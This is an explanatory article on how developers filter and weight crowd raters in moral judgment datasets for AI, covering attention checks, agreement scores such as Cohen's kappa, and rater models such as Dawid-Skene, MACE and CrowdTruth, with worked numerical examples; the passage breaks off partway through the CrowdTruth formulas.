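# Filtering and weighting raters in crowdsourced moral judgment datasets

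## How crowds' moral judgments become training data

A crowdsourced moral judgment dataset pairs short cases with the verdicts of many ordinary people. A case might be a sentence about lying to a friend, a post from social media or a reply from a chatbot. A developer pays people, usually a small sum per case, to say whether it is right, wrong, offensive or acceptable. Developers then train AI systems on the verdicts, or test how closely existing systems match them. Much of this work happens on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where anyone who meets a task's entry conditions can take it on.

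People on these marketplaces often disagree, and some answer without reading, so developers decide whose answers count before training. They may turn people away, discard some people's answers, give some answers more weight, or drop the cases that split opinion. When the task is to say whether a photograph shows a cat, these steps clearly serve to reduce errors. Moral questions have no answer key, so someone who disagrees with the majority may be careless or may hold a minority view, and a filter meant to remove careless people can also remove those with minority views. The choice of filter therefore helps determine which moral views a trained model learns.

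### Raters, items and labels

Papers call the people who do this work annotators, labelers or crowdworkers; "rater" covers all of them. An item is one case that raters judge, and a label is one rater's answer on one item. Majority vote gives each item the single label that most of its raters chose. Suppose that three raters judge four items:

| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
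| Praising a friend's cooking that you disliked | acceptable | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
| Reading a partner's messages in secret | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Leaving a restaurant without paying | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Missing a cousin's wedding to save money | acceptable | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |

A model trained on the last column learns that insincere praise is acceptable, with no trace of the one rater in three who objected.

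Inter-rater agreement measures how often raters give the same label. Ana and Ben match on all four items, and Chloe matches each of them on two, so 8 of the 12 pairwise comparisons agree, or 67%. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Eight of the twelve labels are "wrong", and two people labeling at random in those proportions would match about 56% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report a chance-corrected measure, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

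Chloe answered "wrong" four times. She may have strict standards, or she may have clicked the same button each time without reading, and the table doesn't show which.

### What the datasets contain

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets that test language models' moral judgment. It sorts each dataset by whether its scenarios and labels came from the web, laypeople, scholars or other language models. Most datasets mix several sources.

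The simplest datasets pair a short scenario with a verdict. In one item from ETHICS, a much-reused dataset from 2021, the narrator talks loudly in a crowded cinema, and the label is "morally wrong". For Social-Chem-101, from 2020, crowdworkers wrote down the everyday rule that a situation brought to mind, such as that it is wrong to mock your partner's eating habits. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) added pictures. Its raters scored 21,977 described actions, each paired with one of 8,444 images, from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable).

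Other datasets reuse verdicts that a community has already reached. Scruples draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a lapse and ask whether they were in the wrong. Clausen and colleagues reprint one of its cases, in which a smoker took the stairs to avoid a disabled homeless man asking for cigarettes. Four voters blamed the smoker and seven blamed the other man, so the dataset records the binary label "right" along with the vote counts. The voters came from the forum's membership, and no developer recruited or screened them. Clausen and colleagues describe such social media samples as mostly young men in North America.

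In a preference comparison, a rater judges which of two things is better. Paid raters choose between two actions in a second part of Scruples. Chatbot developers use the same format on a far larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two replies and picks one, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like the one picked.

Offensiveness and safety ratings form a large, separate group. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and classed 99 under toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and safety, and 29 under alignment and RLHF.

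For moral-foundation labels, raters mark which moral concerns a post appeals to and need not say whether they approve. The concerns come from moral foundations theory in psychology, which holds that moral intuitions draw on a small set: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Clausen and colleagues left this kind of label out of their survey. A recent dataset with such labels is *MFTCXplain* (2025), a set of hate speech items for testing models' moral reasoning. It had two trained raters for Portuguese and one each for Persian, Italian and English, so in those three languages one person's reading became the label.

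Testing models is now a prominent use of all this material. Park and colleagues gave their items to six models that read both images and text. They found that none put two actions in the same moral order as the raters more than 62% of the time, even when the raters' average scores differed by a full point. Researchers also use moral items to look for the internal components of models that respond to moral content, as in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses 2,325 scenarios from the Moral Integrity Corpus, in which three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each chatbot response, for work on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make a model reflect differing values instead of a single average.

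Many moral judgment datasets are built from earlier ones. Clausen and colleagues found that 27 of the 45 datasets they studied derive from one another, and they traced most of these back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. Park and colleagues took their starting situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which incorporates rules from Social-Chem-101. The early creators' decisions about raters can therefore affect work done years later, and later users often cannot check those decisions. Social-Chem-101 came with limited demographic information about its raters, and ETHICS came with none.

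Many benchmarks then report a model's "accuracy", meaning the share of items on which it matches the human label. Clausen and colleagues object that the term treats a survey of opinion as moral truth, and prefer "agreement". The choice of word matters because, if the label is a majority vote, a model that sides with Chloe on insincere praise is scored as wrong on that item.

### One item from start to finish

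One item in *MM-SCALE* describes a person who feels overheated and accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The picture shows a public place in daytime and a stranger who looks concerned. Before an item like this is used in a model, a person's view of it can be excluded at five points: recruitment, the qualification test, the attention check, scoring by agreement, and removal of the item.

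Recruitment is the first filter and excludes the most people. Park and colleagues used English-speaking raters in the United States and Britain, and they note that "alignment" in their results means agreement with that group. Someone raised where refusing an elder's offer is an insult might rate the bottle of water differently, but might never be asked. Marketplaces also let developers set conditions on past work, such as a minimum number of completed tasks or a minimum acceptance rate from earlier clients. Even without such conditions, the pool is lopsided. Clausen and colleagues describe crowdworkers as often liberal, younger and North American, and Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labelling tasks are unusable.

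Those who get through may face a qualification test. The developer gives them a few practice items, compares their answers with a key or has an expert judge them, and admits only the people who do well enough. On a moral task, the test measures comprehension if the key covers only the instructions, but if the key includes moral verdicts, candidates can fail for disagreeing with whoever wrote it.

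An attention check is a question with a known answer, placed among the real ones to catch people who are not reading. These checks can exclude very few people. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas run on Prolific, 2,159 of the 2,171 people who finished passed at least two of three checks, and the other 12 were removed. Another 175 survey records were incomplete because people declined consent, withdrew, left the task partly done or ran out of time.

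The remaining raters then label the item. Park and colleagues collected three ratings for each action and averaged them. An average preserves more information than a vote, but ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so readers can't tell them apart unless the developer also publishes the spread, as Park and colleagues did in summary form. Unusually, their software also stored a model's prediction for each action and asked raters to reconfirm any score that differed from it by a point or more. Raters reconfirmed on 5,284 actions and changed their score on 366 of them, about 7%.

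When each item has several labels, developers can compare raters with one another. They usually measure how often each rater agrees with the majority, then retrain, down-weight or remove those who agree too little. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) found that 27 of 82 raters in an emotion dataset had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. Some of these low scores may not reflect frequent disagreement, because kappa can be low even between people who nearly always agree if one label is rare. In a sentiment dataset, White raters agreed with the majority somewhat more than Black raters did, with average scores of 0.42 and 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Neither dataset contains moral judgments, but the sentiment results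 show that a cut-off on agreement would not have affected White and Black raters equally.

Scoring can also affect raters' answers before any scores are calculated. Munir and colleagues report that raters who fear non-payment suppress their own views and guess what the client wants to hear. These raters can pass every filter even though their labels don't reflect their own opinions.

The last point of exclusion removes whole items, along with all their ratings. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) asked raters which moral emotion a YouTube title and thumbnail expressed, settled each label by majority vote and discarded the pairs without a majority. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* kept an item only if at least two thirds of raters picked the option its designers intended as the better one and at least two thirds put the item in its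 intended class, moral or otherwise. Park and colleagues removed less. When three raters gave three different answers about whether the text, the image or both had decided their judgment, they dropped the item from the one task that depended on that answer but kept it in the other two. They kept every moral rating, however widely the raters differed.

The model is trained on the item and its surviving label. How much of the raters' disagreement a later user can recover depends on what the developer publishes. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release: a single combined label, which they found the most common; the share of raters behind each answer; every rater's labels under an anonymous code; and those labels plus the raters' backgrounds. A user who has only the combined label cannot tell a 2–1 vote from a unanimous one.

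### How common each device is

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets of all kinds and recorded which forms of quality control each one mentioned. About 300 of the publications involved human labelling, writing or checking, and the percentages below refer to those.

| Exclusion point | Device that Klie and colleagues counted | Share of papers |
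|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Conditions on past work, such as acceptance rate | 26% |
| Qualification test | Test before the main task | 18% |
| Attention check | Control questions with known answers | 9% |
| Scoring by agreement | Removal of raters for poor work, on this or other evidence | 13% |
| Removal of the item | Filtering based on agreement | 9% |

Of the papers that had to combine several labels into one, 34% used majority vote, the most common method reported. Experts settled the label by hand in 14%, and 1% used statistical models that estimate each rater's reliability. Another 46% described their method unclearly or not at all.

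These counts cover only what papers mention, so real use is probably higher. One researcher did all the coding, and the list of datasets dates from November 2022 and is skewed towards popular datasets from leading conferences. Klie and colleagues expect their figures to make the field look better than it is.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and more detailed audit of disclosure. The researchers used a language model to extract 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, after checking that it matched human coders about as well as they matched each other. Papers stated how they recruited raters for 90.4% of tasks, but described any training for only 18.7% and released their guidelines for 34.1%. Papers on subjective and social topics such as hate speech, where a rater's background matters most, did not report more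 thoroughly overall. The researchers also found no substantial immediate improvement when a major group of language-technology conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022.

Munir and colleagues do not count how often papers use quality-control measures, so their review cannot confirm or update the percentages in the table. They criticize missing documentation, and also the fact that many of the small decisions raters make, such as how to treat a borderline case, are never recorded. Of the 346 papers they reviewed, 252 deal with the Global North and 35 with the Global South.

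## What counts as a bad response when there is no answer key

Developers usually drop raters to improve quality, but "quality" covers four separate properties of a label: whether the rater paid attention to the item, whether they understood it, whether they would give the same label on another day, and whether the label is correct. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) object that researchers commonly reduce these to agreement between raters. Raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

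A label has response validity if it expresses a judgment that the rater holds about the item, whether or not that judgment is correct. The rater must have paid attention and understood the item, and a developer can test for both without taking a moral position. To test attention, they can insert an instruction such as "choose 'neutral' here", or look for raters who finished long stories in a few seconds. To test understanding, they can ask a factual question about the item. For the one about accepting water from a stranger, they might ask whether the bottle was already open. Testing whether a judgment is correct does require a moral position, because someone has to decide which verdicts are right.

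Raters can also check their own work. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people judge whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all the reasons, without names, and said whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their reason. Raters stood by 89% of their own reasons, and much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. The method needs no answer key, so it could work for moral items too. But raters saw their colleagues' reasons along with their own, and on a moral question a retraction might be a change of mind rather than the correction of a mistake.

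Consistency over time is a poor substitute for these checks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They discarded every session with a failed attention check. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone favored the same patient, but only 86–88% of the time on three cases that split opinion. Misclicks probably explain little of this, since a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. People changed their answers more on cases they found difficult. A filter that removed inconsistent raters would therefore remove attentive people because they found some questions difficult.

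*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters' consistency with their own earlier labels could help explain why they disagree with one another. The idea was that raters who disagree but repeat their own labels probably hold different views, while an item is probably unclear if raters also contradict themselves. Sixteen crowdworkers relabeled items after two weeks and matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time, both overall and on offensive language. The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so the figure for ordinary items may be higher. The results did not support the explanation. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their categories did not predict the pattern of agreement, and the experts agreed poorly with each other.

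High consistency doesn't guarantee quality either, since a rater who always presses the same button is perfectly consistent. Shvets (2026) suggests in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that overly stable labels may be a sign that a language model produced them, though the evidence comes from a single human expert rereading three Sumerian myths.

### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Whether developers can also exclude raters for incorrect verdicts depends on what "no ground truth" means. Harvey and colleagues note that the truth behind a label may be unknown or contested, and that there may be no single truth. For moral items, the phrase has at least three meanings.

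The lack of an answer key can mean that there are no moral facts. In that case, no verdict on reading a partner's messages is true or false, and a developer cannot justify dropping a rater by saying that they got it wrong. The developer can still drop a rater for carelessness, because whether the rater read the item doesn't depend on there being moral facts. A developer might also drop verdicts that they don't want a model to learn, such as approval of cruelty, but would have to defend this as a choice of values rather than as the correction of mistakes.

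"No answer key" can also mean that moral facts exist but nobody can independently check raters' answers against them. Some raters would then be better judges than others, and dropping the worse ones would improve the data if a developer could identify them. But any standard for identifying them is also somebody's moral judgment, whether the majority's, an ethicist's or the developer's. Agreement with other raters is evidence of competence only under certain assumptions about how people err. If most raters make the same mistake, for example, a rater who avoids it will seem less competent because they disagree with the majority.

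Verdicts that are beyond reasonable doubt, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong, could serve as an answer key, but only a limited one. Few attentive people would fail such items, and passing them does little to show whose verdict to trust on insincere praise or a missed wedding.

Finally, the target may be only a fact about what some population thinks, such as the share of adults in a country who consider a white lie wrong. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Balancing Quality and Variation* when they judge a filter by how far the average label after filtering is from the average among genuine raters. No sincere label is an error on this view, because each is one person's answer to a survey. Removing people because of their answers biases the result, but removing people who don't belong to the population can improve it. So can removing answers that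 no person gave, such as Harvey and colleagues' example of an AI-generated answer to a task meant to collect human preferences.

Because this target is a number, we can compare the error that careless raters cause with the error that filters cause. Suppose a share *p* of the population considers an act wrong, and a share *c* of raters are careless and answer "wrong" at a rate *q*. The observed share is then (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*, which differs from *p* by *c*(*q* − *p*).

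Suppose the true share of raters who judge an act "wrong" is 30%, but 100 of 1,000 raters click at random between two options. The 900 attentive raters give 270 "wrong" labels and the careless ones about 50, so the estimate is 32%, two points too high. A filter that removes all 100 careless raters and also a fifth of the 270 attentive dissenters leaves 216 "wrong" labels out of 846, or 25.5%, which is 4.5 points too low. With these numbers, even a filter that catches every careless rater makes the estimate less accurate if it removes more than about 9% of the dissenters.

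### The case for filtering, premise by premise

The argument for filtering out careless responses works under all three meanings. It has four premises: some labels express no judgment, those labels give no evidence about the item, the test in use finds them, and the test does not select people by their moral views. If all four are true, a developer can drop the flagged labels without taking sides on any moral question.

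Some labels almost certainly express no judgment. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper survey in which one item told them to choose "neutral". About 11% did not, and two other indicators, based on the pattern of their remaining answers, also suggested carelessness. It is much less certain how common carelessness is. Ertuna and colleagues cite estimates from 3% to 46%, depending on the sample and the detection method.

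A rater who hasn't read an item would have given it the same label whatever it said, so the label isn't evidence about the item. Such labels can still distort a dataset. Ertuna and colleagues found that careless students' answers differed systematically from attentive students', in a way that fits a habit of agreeing with whatever is on the page. Errors like these don't cancel out in a large sample.

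A failed attention check is a reason to distrust the labels around it, but a weaker reason to throw out everything the rater did. Inattention comes in degrees, and a rater who only skims a post for swear words is still responding to part of it. Inattention also varies over the course of a survey, so someone who was careless halfway through may have answered the opening questions properly.

Tests for careless labels can also flag thoughtful answers. Some use statements that supposedly no thoughtful person would accept, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". When Curran and Hauser (2019) had people answer such questions aloud, some gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would have counted as careless. For instance, someone who is paid every two weeks might agree with the statement because that part is true.

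Researchers disagree about what counts as a spammer. Fleisig and colleagues describe one definition in which spammers repeat a pattern to finish quickly, and another in which they answer at random. A test built to catch random answers can miss repeated patterns. It is also hard to measure how well any test works, because records of who was a spammer come mostly from other tests and almost never from raters' own admissions.

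Whether filtering is morally neutral also depends on the test. The attention check in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study offered a choice between two patients, one of whom would lose years of life by getting the transplant, and anyone who picked that patient failed. Almost everybody would find that choice absurd, but marking it wrong is still a moral judgment. If the other patient had a criminal record, a rater who thought that people with such records should never receive scarce organs could read every word and still fail. Slow readers or second-language speakers might fail even a check with no moral content more often than others. If their moral views also differ, removing them will skew the remaining labels toward everyone else's views.

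So the premises about careless labels are fairly secure, and the ones about finding them have to be shown afresh for each test.

### Four difficult raters

Response validity and agreement can come apart completely, as these invented raters show:

| Rater | Reads the item | Understands it | Gives their own judgment of it | Likely agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere outlier | yes | yes | yes | low |
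| Careful rater who misreads an idiom | yes | no | no | high on other items |
| Bored rater who always gives the popular answer | no | no | no | fairly high |
| Rater who reports what others think | yes | yes | no | very high |

A sincere outlier's labels are all valid. Ertuna and colleagues had seven students whose total scores lay more than four standard deviations from the average, and all seven had followed the instruction to choose "neutral". If they had been picking at random among the five options, the chance of all seven passing would have been about 1 in 78,000. The researchers still removed them as a precaution, separately from the screening for carelessness. That may be reasonable when a few extreme scores could distort a statistical model, but in a moral dataset it would delete the views furthest from the average.

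A rater can misread an item and sincerely judge an event it doesn't describe. For example, a rater who reads that a man "pulled his sister's leg" about her exam results might picture an assault and answer "wrong". A developer should drop that label or, better, reword the item. Dropping the rater would discard their valid labels on other items. Second-language speakers are more likely to make this mistake, so dropping raters for it would also leave their moral views underrepresented in the dataset.

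Bored raters are hard to detect, even though their labels don't reflect any views. If "acceptable" is the majority label on 70% of items, a rater who always chooses it matches the majority on 70% of items, which may be more often than a conscientious dissenter does. Fleisig and colleagues simulated raters who always gave a dataset's most common answer. Most of the filters they tried, which use only labeling behavior, were no better at separating careless raters from genuine ones than removing nobody.

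A rater who reports what others think instead of their own view can pass every attention check and comprehension question. A valid response therefore requires the rater to answer the question asked, as well as to pay attention and understand it. Ertuna and colleagues treat deliberately choosing a favorable answer as a separate problem from carelessness. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* likewise lists misrepresentation, misunderstanding, and carelessness as main sources of invalid answers. Some raters already hide their views for fear of not being paid. Filtering by agreement can add to that fear, which makes the dataset look more unanimous than the raters are.

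### Asking for beliefs or applying a rulebook

Reporting what others think is a bad response only if the developer wanted the rater's own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that developers should choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation and state their choice. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters set their beliefs aside and apply a rulebook. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

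What counts as an error depends on whether the task asks raters to apply a rulebook or, as in a descriptive task, to give their own views. Suppose a post viciously insults a politician over a tax plan, and the rulebook counts a post as hate speech only if it is abusive and targets a protected group. A rater who labels the post as hate speech has made a mistake under the rulebook, even if they sincerely find it hateful. In a descriptive task, the same sincere label is a good response. A rater would make an error there by answering "not hateful" while privately thinking otherwise, or by answering without reading the post.

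Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. They had chosen posts that split earlier raters two to one. The first group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and was told to disregard what others might think. The second answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but with only a short definition.

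| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Raters agreed far more when they had detailed rules, which shows that they can put their own views aside when they have something else to apply. It doesn't show that the rules were good, because any sufficiently clear rulebook might produce similar agreement. The control group is the most useful comparison for moral datasets. Its members judged whether each post met a short definition, but still disagreed about as much as people giving their own opinions, and on much the same posts. A developer who asks only whether an action is "morally wrong" gives raters even less guidance, so the answers are probably closer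 to an opinion survey than to the application of a standard.

When raters apply a rulebook, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear, and a developer can retrain the rater or rewrite the rule. A qualification test that scores candidates' verdicts against a key is fair in this case, because it tests whether they can apply the rules. Without a rulebook, disagreement may be a real difference of belief or a slip, and agreement scores don't distinguish between the two. Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the source of a problem before acting on it, and cite a study in which managers blamed raters for widespread disagreement and refused to pay many of them. Widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions or the items were unclear.

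A rulebook moves the moral choice from the raters to whoever writes the rules, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude minority views if marginalized people have no part in the writing. They count it as an advantage that outsiders can read the rules and object to them. Raters must still use their own judgment in cases the rules don't cover. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline a rater relied on for each item, information that most datasets omit. A later user could then distinguish a rater who misapplied a rule from one who correctly applied a bad rule.

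Many datasets do not commit to either approach. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly place two of them, including the one that supplied the posts for their experiment. That dataset's creators gave raters a short definition of hate speech that depended partly on what a post's author seemed to intend. When a rater in such a dataset disagrees with the majority, later users cannot tell whether the rater broke a rule or expressed a view, because the instructions support either interpretation.

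## Scoring raters by their agreement with others

When raters disagree and no rulebook gives the right answer, developers often score each rater by how well their labels match other people's. They then give low scorers less weight or remove them, which is called agreement-based filtering. Some scores are simple percentages, while others come from statistical models that estimate the raters' reliability and the items' answers at the same time. None of these methods requires an answer key, because they all use other raters' labels as evidence of the right answer.

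### Raw match and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score is the share of a rater's items on which they gave the majority label. Some researchers instead average the rater's agreement with each of the other raters. A majority score should leave out the rater's own vote, which can otherwise decide the majority. Suppose a rater picks between two labels at random, and the two other raters disagree on half of the items. The random rater's vote breaks those ties, so they match the majority on all of the tied items and about half of the rest, for a score of about 75%.

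*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) used raw match to exclude workers from a task about word meanings. Passonneau and Carpenter compared each worker's labels with the current majority as the work came in and told those who did very badly to take more care. They blocked five of the 228 workers and later readmitted one. Raw match can also serve as a weight, so that a rater who usually agrees with others counts for more in the vote.

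Either use can favor careless raters over sincere ones. Suppose three raters judge ten acts. The majority calls eight of the acts wrong and two not wrong. Rater A clicks "wrong" every time without reading. Raters B and C read everything and answer sincerely. B dissents on three of the acts that the majority calls wrong. C dissents on two of the acts that the majority calls wrong and on both that it calls not wrong.

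| Rater | Matches on the 8 "wrong" acts | Matches on the 2 "not wrong" acts | Raw match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always clicks "wrong" | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, sincere | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C, sincere | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.25 |

A cut-off of 0.75 on raw match keeps the clicker and drops both of the people who read the items.

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure, has this formula:

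κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the observed share of matches and *e* is the share expected by chance if each person keeps their own proportions of labels. The majority labels 80% of items "wrong" and B labels 50% "wrong", so *e* for B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A labels every item "wrong", so *e* is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. A's observed share is also 0.8, so kappa is 0.

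Kappa therefore reverses the order of A and B, but it puts C below the clicker. C uses "wrong" as often as the majority does, so *e* is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. C's actual agreement is only 0.6, which gives a kappa of −0.25. A developer who removes the lowest scorers first would drop C before A.

Kappa also depends on the direction of a rater's dissent. A strict rater who reads all ten acts and judges them all wrong gives the same labels as A and gets the same kappa of 0. A lenient rater who dissents on two of the "wrong" acts also matches the majority on eight, but gets a kappa of about 0.55. If most acts in a dataset are wrong by majority vote, a cut-off on kappa will tend to remove strict raters before lenient ones.

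Kappa can be very low when some labels are rare, even if raters usually agree. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, one label covers 95% of the items, and raters who match on 90% of items have a kappa of −0.05. Small samples also make agreement estimates very noisy. With only ten items, B's 70% match is compatible with a long-run rate from about 40% to 89%, and A's 80% with one from about 49% to 94%. Passonneau and Carpenter complain that researchers rarely report such intervals for agreement statistics, even though the intervals can be wide enough to span the usual cut-offs.

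In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) averaged each rater's kappa with every other rater and considered using the average as a weight. Fleisig and colleagues used the same average to rank raters and removed them starting with the lowest. Hovy and colleagues object to removal because dropping the rater who agrees least always raises overall agreement, however good that rater's labels were. A developer could keep removing raters until only one was left and agreement was trivially perfect. Higher agreement after filtering is therefore not evidence that the filter removed the right people.

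### Dawid and Skene's error rates

A majority vote counts every rater equally, even if some are much more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate those differences in accuracy. They were thinking of medical records, where several doctors may get different answers when taking the same patient's history and the true answer is unknown.

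Their model has two sets of unknown quantities. The prevalence π(*k*) is the share of items whose true answer is *k*. Each rater also has a table of response rates *r*(*y* | *k*), the probability that they answer *y* when the truth is *k*. If we knew both, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each possible truth for an item:

P(truth is *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × *r*₁(*y*₁ | *k*) × *r*₂(*y*₂ | *k*) × …

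In practice we know neither the true answers nor the raters' response rates, so software estimates both. It typically starts by provisionally treating the raters' votes as the true answers and calculating each rater's response rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable true answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, with moral labels substituted, shows how the model can overrule a majority. Suppose that 20% of acts are truly wrong. Two raters call an act wrong and a third calls it not wrong. The first rater says "wrong" about 75% of the truly wrong acts and 40% of the others, the second about 65% and 30%, and the third about 90% and 20%. The two possibilities then compare as follows:

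- wrong: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- not wrong: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the act is wrong is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. It is low despite the 2–1 vote because wrong acts are uncommon in this example and the third rater is the most accurate.

The model also gives clickers no weight. Rater A says "wrong" whatever the truth is, so A's label multiplies both lines by 1 and cancels out. Developers don't have to remove raters like A, which is why Passonneau and Carpenter kept the labels of the workers they had blocked. Developers normally use the model to weight raters, although they can also use it to remove anyone whose response rates barely depend on the truth.

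Rater C fares worse. C said "not wrong" about two of the eight acts the majority judged wrong, and about neither of the two it judged not wrong. If the model provisionally treats the majority's verdicts as true, it will count a "not wrong" from C as evidence that an act is wrong. The raw counts would make it proof, but software usually adds a little to each count to prevent such extremes. This reversal makes sense for saboteurs, since someone who always gives the false answer is as informative as someone who always gives the true one. But it can also make the vote of a sincere rater like C count for the opposite of what C believes.

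The labels alone also cannot establish whether most raters are usually right or usually wrong. A solution in which most raters are right 90% of the time fits the labels exactly as well as one in which the true answer on every item is swapped and the same raters are right 10% of the time. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, resolved such ambiguities with a small sample of items whose answers they knew, about five for each possible answer. For moral items, those answers would have to come from somebody's moral judgment. Without such answers, the developer has to assume that most raters are right most of the time.

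### MACE

MACE, which stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model that Hovy and colleagues designed around carelessness. Each rater has a probability θ of answering truthfully on any given item, and a truthful answer is always correct. Otherwise, the rater ignores the item and draws an answer from a personal careless pattern ξ, such as "wrong" every time. The probability of the label *y* when the truth is *k* is then

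P(*y* | *k*) = θ × *m* + (1 − θ) × ξ(*y*)

where *m* is 1 if *y* is the true answer and 0 if it isn't. Hovy and colleagues admit that people who try don't always succeed. They accepted the simplification so that the model could concentrate on finding labels that are unrelated to the truth.

We can see what this does to the three raters by treating the majority's verdicts as the truth. With two labels, the best-fitting θ is then 1 minus the rater's rate of dissent on the "wrong" acts, minus their rate of dissent on the "not wrong" acts, or 0 if the result is negative:

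- A: 1 − 0/8 − 2/2 = 0
- B: 1 − 3/8 − 0/2 = 0.625
- C: 1 − 2/8 − 2/2 = −0.25, so 0

The model attributes all dissent to carelessness. It therefore estimates that B is careless 37.5% of the time and always clicks "not wrong" when careless, and that C, like A, is careless on every item.

This is a sensible way to treat dissent when items do have known answers. Paun and colleagues applied MACE to labels from a game in which players mark how phrases in a text refer to things. Some players had confessed to spamming. Their median accuracy was 55%, and the best reached about 74%, because the easiest label to click was often correct. MACE estimated θ at 0 for a confessed spammer who gave that label almost every time, compared with 0.92 for one of the game's established good players.

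Hovy and colleagues mainly use θ as a weight, and consider it an advantage that MACE discards nobody. They also suggest inviting trustworthy raters back and blocking untrustworthy ones. Fleisig and colleagues report that other researchers have removed raters whose θ fell below a threshold chosen by experiment. One version of MACE uses a prior that favors raters being truthful either nearly always or hardly ever, which pulls the estimates away from middling values like B's.

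### CrowdTruth's worker quality score

Raters may also disagree because the item is unclear. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, try to allow for this by scoring raters and items together. A rater's worker quality score (WQS) is the product of two kinds of agreement:

WQS(*i*) = WWA(*i*) × WUA(*i*)

Worker–worker agreement (WWA) is the rater's average similarity to each colleague *j* on each item *u* that both labeled. Worker–unit agreement (WUA) is the average similarity between the rater's answer and everybody else's pooled answers. Both are weighted averages:

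WWA(*i*) = Σ sim(*i*, *j*, *u*) × WQS(*j*) × UQS(*u*) / Σ WQS(*j*) × UQS(*u*)

WUA(*i*) = Σ sim(*i*, rest, *u*) × UQS(*u*) / Σ UQS(*u*)

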